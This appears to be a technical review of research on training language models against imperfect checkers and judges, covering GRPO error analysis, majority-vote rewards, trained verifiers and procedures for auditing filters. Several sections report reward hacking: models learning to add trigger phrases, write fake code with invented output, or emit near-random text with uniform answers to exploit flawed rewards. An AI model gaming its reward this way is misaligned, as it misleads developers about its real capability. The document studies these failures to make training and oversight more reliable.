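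The same thing happens within a loop as its student improves. Over the three rounds in the error-floor example, the filter's precision rises from 83% to 88% while its false-accept rate climbs from 30% to 77%. Precision rises because the student makes fewer mistakes, even though the filter catches a smaller share of them.

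## Reinforcement learning with a checker that errs

In rejection sampling, the filter scores the answers before training begins, so its mistakes do not affect what the model writes until the next round. Reinforcement learning updates the model after every small batch, often hundreds of times in a run. If some feature earns an answer a high score without making it right, each update makes that feature more common, and the filter's false-accept rate can climb during the run.

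GRPO, the usual method in this research, weights each answer by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations. A single false accept therefore changes the weight of every answer in the group. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and the filter accepts only those two. Each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If the filter also accepts one wrong answer, all three accepted answers get +1.29.

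Results from two 2026 papers seem to conflict on how much checker errors matter. In one, a model learned almost as well when the grades were reversed for a fifth of its groups. In the other, training with a checker that accepted every correct answer still drove accuracy close to zero.

### Random errors on coding problems

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP and evaluated it on 90 others with accurate tests. In their main runs, they picked groups at random during training and reversed every test result in them. They made a new random choice each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed results in one pass usually had correct ones in the next.

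With accurate grades, the programs passed 89.0% of the tests late in training, counting small penalties for bad formatting. The score stayed within 1 point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are uncertain; at 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Gupta and Joshi more cautiously report that the best score stays within 2 points of the clean run when up to 15% of groups are reversed.

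Reversing a group turns each reward r into 1 − r, which flips the sign of every weight. If accurate grades would give an answer the weight A, and a reversal happens with probability q, the average weight is

(1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A

At q = 0.2, 60% of the signal remains, and it still favors correct answers. At q = 0.5, only the formatting penalties remain, which Plesner and colleagues left unchanged.

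Errors in individual answers did more damage than errors in whole groups. Reversing 10% of answers lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while reversing 10% of groups lowered it to 89.1%. One likely reason is that reversing a whole group of correct programs leaves their rewards equal, while reversing only some creates the false signal seen in the earlier GRPO example. The comparison includes only two runs with individual errors.

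Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with judge models that predicted whether each program would pass. The model started at 48.7% and reached 87.1% when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, even as the judge gave it higher and higher scores. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, so low recall doesn't explain the difference. The smaller judge had lower precision, though precision also depends on how good the programs are.

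Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), before checkers of this kind became common. They studied the learned reward models used in RLHF and found that as training raised the reward model's score, true quality first improved and then declined.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can always compute the right answer. They trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and built specific errors into an otherwise exact checker. Some errors were random, while others depended on a feature of the answer that a model could learn to produce or avoid. The table shows accuracy on new sums (%).

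| Errors in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
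| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and the rejected format lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points, while the false accepts that depended on a feature lowered it by at least 16. Even the middle results are less impressive than they look, since the untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3% with less random sampling.

When the checker accepted near misses, its false-accept rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then received the same reward, so training stalled. Rewarding a polite word also stalled training, but the models mostly put the word in front of sound working. Rewarding the name of a programming language led them to write text that looked like code and invent its output, which ruined their ability to do arithmetic.

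Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They calculate GRPO weights from the true answers and average them over the answers that contain the trigger. A negative value means answers with the trigger are worse than average. They ran about 60 further experiments, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. One phrase had a conditional advantage of −0.13 and appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers. Accuracy fell to 2% in that run. Another phrase had almost the same value, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial answers. It faded during training, and accuracy reached 89%. When the phrase had a positive value, training usually stalled partway.

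The false-accept rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In another test, the researchers made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the models ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

False rejections were easier to work around. When one checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But a model can find a workaround only if some of its answers pass. If a filter rejects everything in a domain, the model learns nothing there and may forget the skill while training on other domains.

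### When learning runs backwards

Rad and colleagues derived their dividing line for GRPO from a bandit model, which treats each prompt as a repeated choice among a few kinds of answer, some right and some wrong. On average, a correct answer earns a reward of t (the filter's recall) and a wrong one earns f (its false-accept rate). Subtracting the group average doesn't change the difference between them, so after GRPO divides by the standard deviation s, correct answers lead by

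(t − f) / s

If the model has one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong one, its accuracy p changes at a rate proportional to

[(t − f) / s] × p²(1 − p)²

The sign of t − f determines the direction of learning. The second factor slows learning when the model is almost always wrong or almost always right. In the earlier three-domain example, where p is 0.30, correct answers score 1.42 standard deviations higher than incorrect ones in domain A, the same in B, and 0.42 lower in C.

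Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with a checker that made random errors. Before training, the model scored about 12.8% on 594 held-out problems. The table shows its average accuracy after two passes through the training data.

| Recall t | False-accept rate f | t − f | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
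| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Two of these settings have exactly the error rates of domains A and B, and the last is slightly milder than C. At a value of −0.1, the model lost 12.6 points, more than twice what it gained at +0.7. Part of that drop may have another cause, because the training software scored overlong answers as failures, and models that are performing badly may write longer answers.

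The theory predicts that when t is larger than f, random errors only slow learning down. Many training runs penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. With that penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on t − f, above the starting accuracy if t − f is positive and below it if t − f is negative. In a domain like C, the penalty can limit the loss but cannot turn it into a gain.

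The collapse that Egashira and colleagues caused does not fit this rule. Their checker accepted every correct answer, so t was 1 and t − f could not be negative, yet accuracy fell to 0.6%. The bandit model assumes that the filter's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. When the errors depend on another feature, training can favor answers with that feature even if t is larger than f overall.

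### Three kinds of error

Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the conflict by separating errors the model can reproduce from those it can't. Random errors mostly slow learning. False accepts that the model can learn to trigger lead to a plateau or a collapse. Errors tied to particular inputs, such as a wrong entry in an answer key, either reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm, because the model cannot produce more of them by changing how it writes.

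In one cited study, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, and to 75.9% with accurate rewards. A cited study of input-tied errors replaced correct entries in the answer key with the model's own wrong answers. This lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when it affected 10% of the entries, and by 9.8 points when it affected all of them. In contrast, faulty tests for Python problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed held-out accuracy.

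*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a reason why random errors do so little damage. Training adds up the gradients from every prompt in a batch and makes one change to the shared weights. If 64 prompts have wrong labels and the resulting gradient errors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and their sum is about 8 times as long as one error (the square root of 64). If all 64 point the same way, the sum is 64 times as long. The signal from correct labels has a shared direction, so it grows faster than the sum of unrelated errors as the batch gets larger.

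In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, reversing up to 30% of the correct labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same share by a common rule, which penalized the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, destroyed it. A filter with a consistent bias in one subject is more like the second case, since it makes the same kind of mistake across prompts.

The shared weights also complicate the bandit model's predictions for separate domains. Wilson and colleagues found that a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A domain with bad labels could therefore still improve if it used the same skills as a well-graded domain, and errors elsewhere could harm a well-graded one. Gupta and Joshi cite a possible example of such harm, in which Llama-3.2-3B's score on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge fell from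 73.9% to 43.9% after it trained on mathematics with uncorrected reward errors.

Tolerance also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, corrupted the answer key in mathematics, science and graph problems. Qwen models tolerated many wrong labels in mathematics and science, where they had extensive pretraining. On graph problems, which are rare in pretraining data, their held-out scores fell once half the prompts had wrong labels. Llama models were just as fragile in mathematics. Their training reward still rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, so it could not be used to detect that they were fitting wrong answers.

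Two warnings apply to all of this evidence. First, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Second, some Qwen models can complete MATH-500 problems from memory. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on that benchmark when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

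### Stronger models and harder problems

Judges also miss more errors as the generator gets stronger, as the rejection rates of 68% and 17% cited earlier show. In *Variation in Verification*, the source of those figures, Zhou and colleagues also found that problem difficulty mainly affected how judges assessed correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that a judge wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, and on hard problems their solution may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on a set of hard problems. In GRPO, these rejections would teach the model to avoid some of its rare correct answers to the problems it most needs to learn.

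Their results also suggest that t − f can have different signs in different domains. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's recall and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so

t − f = 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1

On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy leveled off at about 0.65 even for the more capable judges, which makes t − f about +0.3. On hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, it was below 0.5, so t − f was negative. Under the bandit model, training with such a judge would improve mathematics and damage ordinary-language reasoning. This remains a prediction, because Zhou and colleagues measured the judges on fixed sets of answers and did not train on their verdicts.

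### Majority vote as the reward

A vote among the model's own answers can replace the checker. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem and rewarded those that matched the most common one. They compared this with ordinary training against an answer key and tested both resulting models on held-out competition problems.

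At first, accuracy improved at about the same pace with voting as with the answer key. When the training problems came from MATH or from past AIME competitions, the two methods also reached about the same peak. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the voting run's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the answer-key run kept improving. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Since these answers always agreed, they earned the highest possible reward. Longer training on MATH led to a similar collapse.

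Voting works early on partly because it can give the right reward even when the winning answer is wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the winning answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. If a wrong answer wins with 4 votes out of 32 and the other 28 answers are wrong in different ways, the vote correctly rejects all 28. As the model becomes more consistent, a wrong winner collects more votes, so more of the rewards are wrong. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

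*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Wilson and colleagues argue that the proof, which considers one prompt at a time, leaves out how training on one prompt affects answers to others. On five models, they found that voting and an answer key pushed the weights in the same direction on average. In their training run, the majority answer on held-out problems changed from wrong to correct about three times as often as resampling alone would produce, though training on the answer key still gave better final results. They expect voting to fail where the model makes the same error on many prompts, as with a common misconception, so a subject full of misconceptions could get worse while others improve.

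Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which voting made 21.6% of problems unsolvable and only 0.7% newly solvable, while accuracy on a single try stayed flat or rose.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems with known answers and used them to stop training near its peak. They also took the votes from the original model, which kept training stable at similar accuracy. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data. The frequency of the winning answer identified easy problems well enough that this method needed no answer key.

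Newer methods try to make the vote harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) adds rephrased versions of the questions. On three Qwen models trained on MATH, this kept the vote's accuracy stable, while it fell sharply with ordinary voting. But Gupta and Joshi note that methods without outside information cannot correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

A small amount of outside checking did better in the reviewed studies. JURY-RL accepts a winning answer only if the proof checker Lean can verify it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the answer key. The check is imperfect because software must first translate the answer into a formal statement, and only 84.5% of the answers the check accepted were correct. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems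 deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

Even a check with low precision can help if it only changes how much each answer counts in a vote. One group gave extra weight to answers that passed a tool-based check with a precision of 25% to 39%. The weighted vote beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same check to discard answers made the results worse.

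## Training the filter as well as the generator

Filters tend to miss more errors as the generator improves, so a fixed filter can eventually limit the loop. Training the filter too should raise the generator's accuracy. Several experiments support this, but in the most detailed one, most of the generator's unaided gain did not depend on the trained filter.

### Learning from rejected solutions

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a verifier partly on the wrong solutions that STaR discards. In each of three rounds, a Llama 2 or Code Llama model wrote 16 solutions to every problem in GSM8K or MBPP, which were checked against an answer key or a set of tests. The correct solutions were added to the generator's training data. A separate verifier was trained with DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, and the probability it gave a solution was used as that solution's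 score.

Choosing the highest-scoring of 64 solutions raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 points in code, compared with earlier self-training and verification methods. Three rounds also worked better than one with the same number of samples. The advantage carried over from GSM8K to easy MATH problems and from MBPP to HumanEval, although both pairs are closely related.

These gains came from selecting answers at the time of use. Hosseini and colleagues also tried the verifier inside the loop on MBPP, using it to choose up to eight correct programs per problem as training data, but this brought no substantial gain. The tests had already removed the failing programs, so the verifier had few errors left to catch. Learning to judge solutions also made the verifier worse at solving problems itself, starting after a small number of training updates.

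### A verifier for the verifier

An answer key is no help with proofs, where the reasoning is the answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes proofs in ordinary language and learns from a trained verifier. Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. If the experts' score was s and the verifier's was s′, the reward was

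1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a proof 0 earns the full reward even if the flaw it describes does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's critiques, and used those grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's grade, which removed most of the benefit of inventing flaws.

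The average quality of the critiques, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the verifier was trained to earn high grades from the meta-verifier, the improvement may be partly an artifact.

The verifier then supplied the reward for the generator, which wrote a proof followed by an assessment of it. For correctly formatted output, the reward was

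0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

A worthless proof could still score up to 0.24 if the self-assessment accurately described the proof's flaws, but it scored zero if the self-assessment called it complete.

To keep the verifier up to date with the generator, Shao and colleagues ran it many times on each new proof, used the meta-verifier to confirm any reported flaws, and retrained the verifier on the resulting labels. If one run misses a flaw 70% of the time and the runs are independent, all eight of eight runs miss it only 6% of the time. Repetition does not help with a flaw the verifier never detects. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced expert labels entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments. By contrast, the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding, which had no expert grades to learn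 from, drifted toward high scores.

Using heavy computation at inference, the final model solved five of the six 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, according to expert graders. These scores do not separately measure the effect of retraining the verifier.

### Learning to criticize without the reference

Expert grades are expensive. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used reference solutions instead. A final-answer label can teach a verifier that a solution is wrong, but not where it goes wrong. A model that cannot find the error alone can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. The method, self-trained verification, teaches the model to do without that help:

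1. The generator attempts a problem.
2. One copy of the verifier, the teacher, sees the problem, the attempt and the reference solution.
3. Another copy, the student, sees only the problem and the attempt, and writes a verdict with a criticism.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities for each word toward the teacher's. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts.

If x is the problem, y the attempt and r the reference solution, the training loss is

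D[V(·|x, y), V*(·|x, y, r)] + λ × (verdict loss)

V and V* are the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible response, D measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the weight of the verdict reward. After training, the verifier no longer needs the reference solution.

Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier. They took difficult mathematics problems from DAPO and grouped them by how often the model solved them in 32 attempts. It never solved the "Hardest" problems and solved the "Hard" ones less than 20% of the time. After they removed test problems that closely resembled training problems, about 150 remained in each group. The generator could revise its answer in up to 20 cycles, stopping as soon as the verifier accepted it.

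They say accuracy on hard mathematics roughly doubled, but that applies at most to the Hardest group. Accuracy there reached 5.5%, so doubling means a gain of about 3 points. In the Hard group, accuracy rose from 20.6% with the untrained verifier to 27.4% with the trained one, a gain of 6.8 points, or about a third.

The gains in science were much larger. On SciKnowEval, which covers biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, accuracy rose from 1.5% without a verifier to 21.0% with the trained verifier on the Hardest questions, and from 11.5% to 42.4% on the Hard ones. The untrained verifier had made almost no difference. Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times as large, scored 8.0% and 23.6%, though without any cycles of revision.

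Simpler ways of training the verifier did poorly on mathematics. Fine-tuning it on the teacher's criticisms did not improve it, possibly because it was never trained to continue from its own text. Rewarding it only for correct verdicts helped slightly. A version of DeepSeekMath-V2's method had little effect, but it used GPT-5.2 in place of the original meta-verifier, so it was not a fair test.

Self-trained verification improved both the verdicts and the criticism. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained one's precision was three to five times as high. To measure the effect of the criticism alone, Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with correct ones. On Hard problems, scores were 5.2 points higher with the untrained verifier's criticism than with only a statement that the answer was wrong, and another 3.2 points higher with the trained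 verifier's criticism.

The trained verifier could still give a correct verdict for a bad reason. In a problem about a slow watch, it rightly rejected the final answer, but it criticized an elapsed time of 140 hours and then gave 140 hours as the correct value. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier is meant to penalize this kind of mistake.

### Putting the verifier inside training

A second experiment started from a Qwen3-8B generator that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. During further training, the generator attempted a problem, received criticism from the trained verifier and revised its answer. The verifier did not change during this stage. The answer key remained the filter, because the reward depended on whether the final answer matched it.

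The generator's accuracy on its first attempt, without any verifier, rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on Hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on Hard ones. The 30% improvement that Wu and Raghunathan emphasize is the relative gain on Hard problems, where accuracy rose 11 percentage points. Their 33% figure for the generator and verifier working together is also relative. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps brought no gain.

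The comparison below separates the effect of the trained verifier from the effect of practice in revising. The figures are accuracy (%), averaged over the two groups.

| Training of the generator | First attempt | After 20 cycles of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Revision with the generator's own criticism | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| First half of the reference solution as a hint | 29.1 | 38.5 |
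| Revision with the trained verifier's criticism | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Training with the trained verifier raised the generator's unaided accuracy on first attempts by 7.5 points. Revising with its own criticism accounted for 6.1 of those points, so the better verifier added only 1.4. Wu and Raghunathan likewise attribute most of the training gain to the cycle of checking and revising. The trained verifier added more, 3.9 points, when it was also present at the time of use.

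This result is encouraging for problems that have known answers but no worked solutions, since self-criticism needed only the answers. It is weaker evidence that improving a filter improves the generator, because the filter never changed. The generator's tests also covered only mathematics, so they could not have shown whether it got worse in other domains.

### What happens when the verifier stops learning

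Another way to test the filter's contribution is to freeze it while the generator keeps learning. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this in a loop without an answer key. One model wrote solutions to MATH problems, and the most common answer served as the label. The same model learned to approve solutions with that answer and reject those with the rarest answer. If it rejected most of the solutions it checked that had the most common answer, the loop skipped the problem.

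For Qwen3-1.7B, average first-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks was 33.1% with ordinary voting and 36.9% with the full method. Freezing the verifier lowered it to 33.4%, which erased nearly all of the gain. When the verifier was trained as usual, its false-accept rate (the share of wrong majority answers it kept) fell from about 0.78 to about 0.50, while its recall (the share of correct ones it kept) stayed near 0.95.

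Cleaner labels may not explain the whole difference, because the generator and verifier shared the same weights. A version that trained the verifier but did not use it to remove problems scored 34.6%. Training the model to judge and correct solutions may therefore have improved the generator directly.

*Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, November 2026) found a similar drawback in a vision-language model. The study trained Qwen3.5-2B to judge whether a caption matches an image. The model changed one detail of a correct caption, such as "four divers" to "five divers", judged the result, tried to repair it and judged the repair. The table shows average scores on tests of such details and on a broader set of image tasks.

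| Version | Fine detail | Broader tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.22 | 58.77 |
| Verifier frozen at its starting state | 85.12 | 59.81 |
| Separate frozen verifier | 86.07 | 60.54 |
| Verifier learns with the other roles | 86.85 | 61.03 |

Freezing the model's own verifier lowered the scores by 1.73 and 1.22 points, about half of each gain. Using a separate frozen verifier lowered them by only 0.78 and 0.49 points, so a good fixed filter can provide much of the benefit. The comparison also favors training the verifier because the final model takes these tests as a verifier, so the results are not evidence about a separate generator.

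Updating the filter as the generator changes also helps with code. In *V1* (2026), training a verifier on the generator's current programs worked better on every benchmark than training it on programs from the starting model.

A verifier that learns from imperfect labels can also get worse. When Pan and colleagues combined voting with an existing training method that did not balance correct and incorrect examples, the verifier learned to reject nearly everything, a failure that a fixed verifier would have avoided. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero, and first-attempt accuracy then collapsed too.

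### Trained verifiers outside their domains

Wu and Raghunathan suggest that their method addresses a weakness common to many domains. The method also worked in science, but they applied it there separately, so their results don't show that a verifier trained on mathematics can judge science.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested transfer directly in *VersaPRM*. They weighted votes among 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B using verifiers trained to score each step of a mathematical solution. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with an unweighted vote, on up to 150 college-level questions per subject.

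| Subject | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +4.80 | +1.73 |
| Physics | +2.94 | +3.34 |
| Chemistry | +2.00 | +1.46 |
| Law | +0.35 | +1.31 |
| Philosophy | +0.34 | −0.13 |
| History | +0.20 | +0.67 |

The benefit extended to subjects that use mathematics but was nearly zero in others. One question is worth about 0.67 points, so most of the differences in law, philosophy and history are too small to be meaningful. The verifiers did no clear harm in those subjects, but they would give a self-training loop little useful signal.

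Training the verifier on many subjects helped. In law, its gain over voting was 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen verifier. But the training labels came from a larger model that had seen the correct answers. When Zeng and colleagues removed both the answers and the definitions of a good step from that model's instructions, agreement on solutions it had previously called correct fell from 83% to 7%. The check covered only 30 questions and does not show which removal mattered more.

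Other transfer results are mixed. Training on mathematics with CoVerRL made two Qwen models 19 and 23 points more accurate at judging their own answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The same training lowered Llama-3.2-3B's judging accuracy on GPQA from 56.9% to 55.2%, even though it raised that accuracy by about 20 points or more on all three mathematics benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues found a clearer loss on ViVerBench, another test of visual verification, where the average score over three training runs fell 2.04 points. Scores on MathVista and MMMU fell by 0.86 and 0.39 points, while the score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, rose by 0.95. The model therefore became better at judging captions without becoming better at judging images in general.

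### Domains without reference solutions

Self-trained verification needs reference solutions to train its verifier, and many essay prompts and requests for advice have none. Wu and Raghunathan did not test the method on code or open-ended reasoning. If developers can improve filters only where references exist, other domains may fall behind.

A majority vote among the model's answers could supply labels instead, but mainly where the model is already reliable. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, train a verifier on problems where most of the model's answers agree, then use it where they disagree. They measured gains over voting of more than 5 points at best on low-agreement problems and almost none on the others. The verifier would still learn to accept any error that most of the answers share.

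An experiment with ordinary reinforcement learning suggests that domains without references would lag rather than regress. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts. With mathematics prompts and an answer checker, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 71.6% to 79.8%, and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. With chat prompts and a reward model, the two scores reached 79.2% and 61.2%. Training with the answer checker therefore improved chat, but much less than training with the reward model did. However, the starting model had no chat training, so it had little chat skill to lose.

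## Checking the filter in each domain

The verifiers that Zeng and colleagues tested helped in mathematics but barely in law or history. Even a fixed filter also tends to miss more errors as the generator improves. Developers therefore need to measure a filter separately in each domain, on the current generator's answers, before using it to select training data.

### The audit, step by step

1. Sample answers from the current generator in each domain, using the prompts and settings of the coming round. Take one answer per question, because a filter that accepts one wrong answer to a question often accepts similar ones.
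2. Obtain true labels from a source outside the loop, such as a hidden answer key, a more thorough test suite or human experts who cannot see the filter's verdicts.
3. Run the filter on the same answers, exactly as it will run in training. Calculate its precision, recall and false-accept rate for each domain.
4. If the filter gives scores, choose a threshold for each domain that reaches the desired precision. Then check that threshold on a second labeled sample, since it will look better on the sample used to choose it.
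5. If no threshold makes recall clearly higher than the false-accept rate, use a different filter in that domain. Dropping the domain from training avoids learning its errors but risks forgetting.
6. Repeat with fresh answers after every round, and whenever the filter's model, prompt or settings change.

For DPO, the audit should also count reversed pairs, because precision alone did not distinguish MathVista from MMMU in Lin's experiments.

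### How many answers to label

Only wrong answers provide information about the false-accept rate. If that rate is f and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that it rejects all of n wrong answers is

(1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.05 and n = 60, the chance of seeing no false accepts is 4.6%. Developers who find none among 60 wrong answers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. When there are no false accepts, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 wrong answers. With three false accepts among 60, the observed rate is 5%, but the upper limit is about 12%.

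If a generator is right 90% of the time, finding 60 wrong answers requires labeling about 600 answers. Auditing five such domains would take about 3,000 labels per round.

How low the false-accept rate must be depends on the generator's accuracy. Rearranging the precision formula shows that a filter with recall t reaches a precision of at least P when

f ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × t × (1 − P) / P

where p is the generator's accuracy. The table assumes a recall of 0.9 and an audit that finds no false accepts.

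| Generator's accuracy | Labels to show f is below 5% | Highest f that gives 95% precision | Labels to show f is below that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 43% | 60 |
| 50% | 120 | 4.7% | 124 |
| 30% | 86 | 2.0% | 210 |
| 10% | 67 | 0.5% | 631 |

In rejection sampling, a domain where the generator is weak needs the strictest filter and the largest audit. In reinforcement learning, the filter needs a low false-accept rate even where the generator is strong, because the model can learn to write whatever the filter wrongly accepts, as in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

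### A judge that always gave the same score

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, describe a filter that failed without an error message. They work at Uniphore, whose platform hosts AI agents that hold conversations and update business systems. Before fine-tuning a model, the platform builds a training set from records of an agent's work on a few "seed" tasks. A judge model scores the set's diversity from 0 to 1, and the platform does not train on sets that score too low. The judge's prompt included the most common task's share of the set, along with instructions to reward a wide range of seed tasks and penalize sets dominated by a few.

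Wang and Qi varied that share from 33% to 83% and kept everything else the same. With three seed tasks, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs. It returned the same score when they removed every mention of imbalance from the prompt, so it had not been using that information. The developers had assumed the filter worked because it always returned a score.

The same judge responded to imbalance in some other settings. With six seed tasks, its average score fell from 0.938 to 0.371 as the imbalance grew. With a different agent, it responded when there were three seed tasks but not when there were four, five or eight. Nine of the 37 configurations produced a constant score, and all nine used Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three judges. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 responded to imbalance on inputs where Haiku did not.

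This judge scored whole training sets, so the case doesn't provide a false-accept rate for individual answers. A filter that used a constant score would accept every set or none, depending on the pass mark. The case still shows why developers should test a filter in each setting where they use it.

Wang and Qi recommend two quick tests that need no labels. The first is to delete the property the filter should detect and see whether the scores change, which took them 40 calls. The second is to check that the requested settings take effect. Three of theirs did not, including the required output format, which a company gateway removed from requests without warning. A judge that passes both tests may still be inaccurate, but failing either is a reason to fix it before paying for labels.

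A more explicit prompt corrected the judge. Wang and Qi told it to give a score of at most 0.10 if one seed task supplied more than half of the examples. It did so in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the original prompt.

### Verifier strength and recoverability

Wang and Qi propose that a platform should change an agent without human approval only if it has measured two things. The first, verifier strength (σ), is the Matthews correlation between the filter's verdicts and those of a trusted reference. If a is the share of answers the filter accepts, it equals

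σ = (t − f) × √[p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a))]

σ is 1 when the filter accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, 0 when it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative when it favors wrong ones. In the earlier three-domain example, σ is 0.65 in domain A, 0 in B and −0.19 in C. Accuracy can be misleading because a filter that accepts everything from a generator with 90% accuracy is itself 90% accurate, even though its σ is 0.

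The second measure, recoverability, is whether developers can undo a change without relying on the filter again, and how much of the old behavior returns. Wang and Qi tested this on edits to an agent's prompt, and restoring a saved copy brought back the original behavior. When they hid the old prompt and had a model write a replacement, the share of tasks whose outcomes differed from the original agent's was 16 percentage points higher than random variation would explain. Saving the weights from every round gives a self-training loop the same protection, although Wang and Qi did not test weight updates.

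τ²-bench is a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. On its airline tasks, a judge model had a σ of 0.70, and a program that compared the agent's actions with a reference solution had a σ of 0.67. But the judge accepted 10% of failed attempts and rejected 21% of successful ones, while the program accepted 21% and rejected 12%. Reporting only σ in an audit would hide this difference, which matters because false accepts do more damage than false rejects in rejection sampling.

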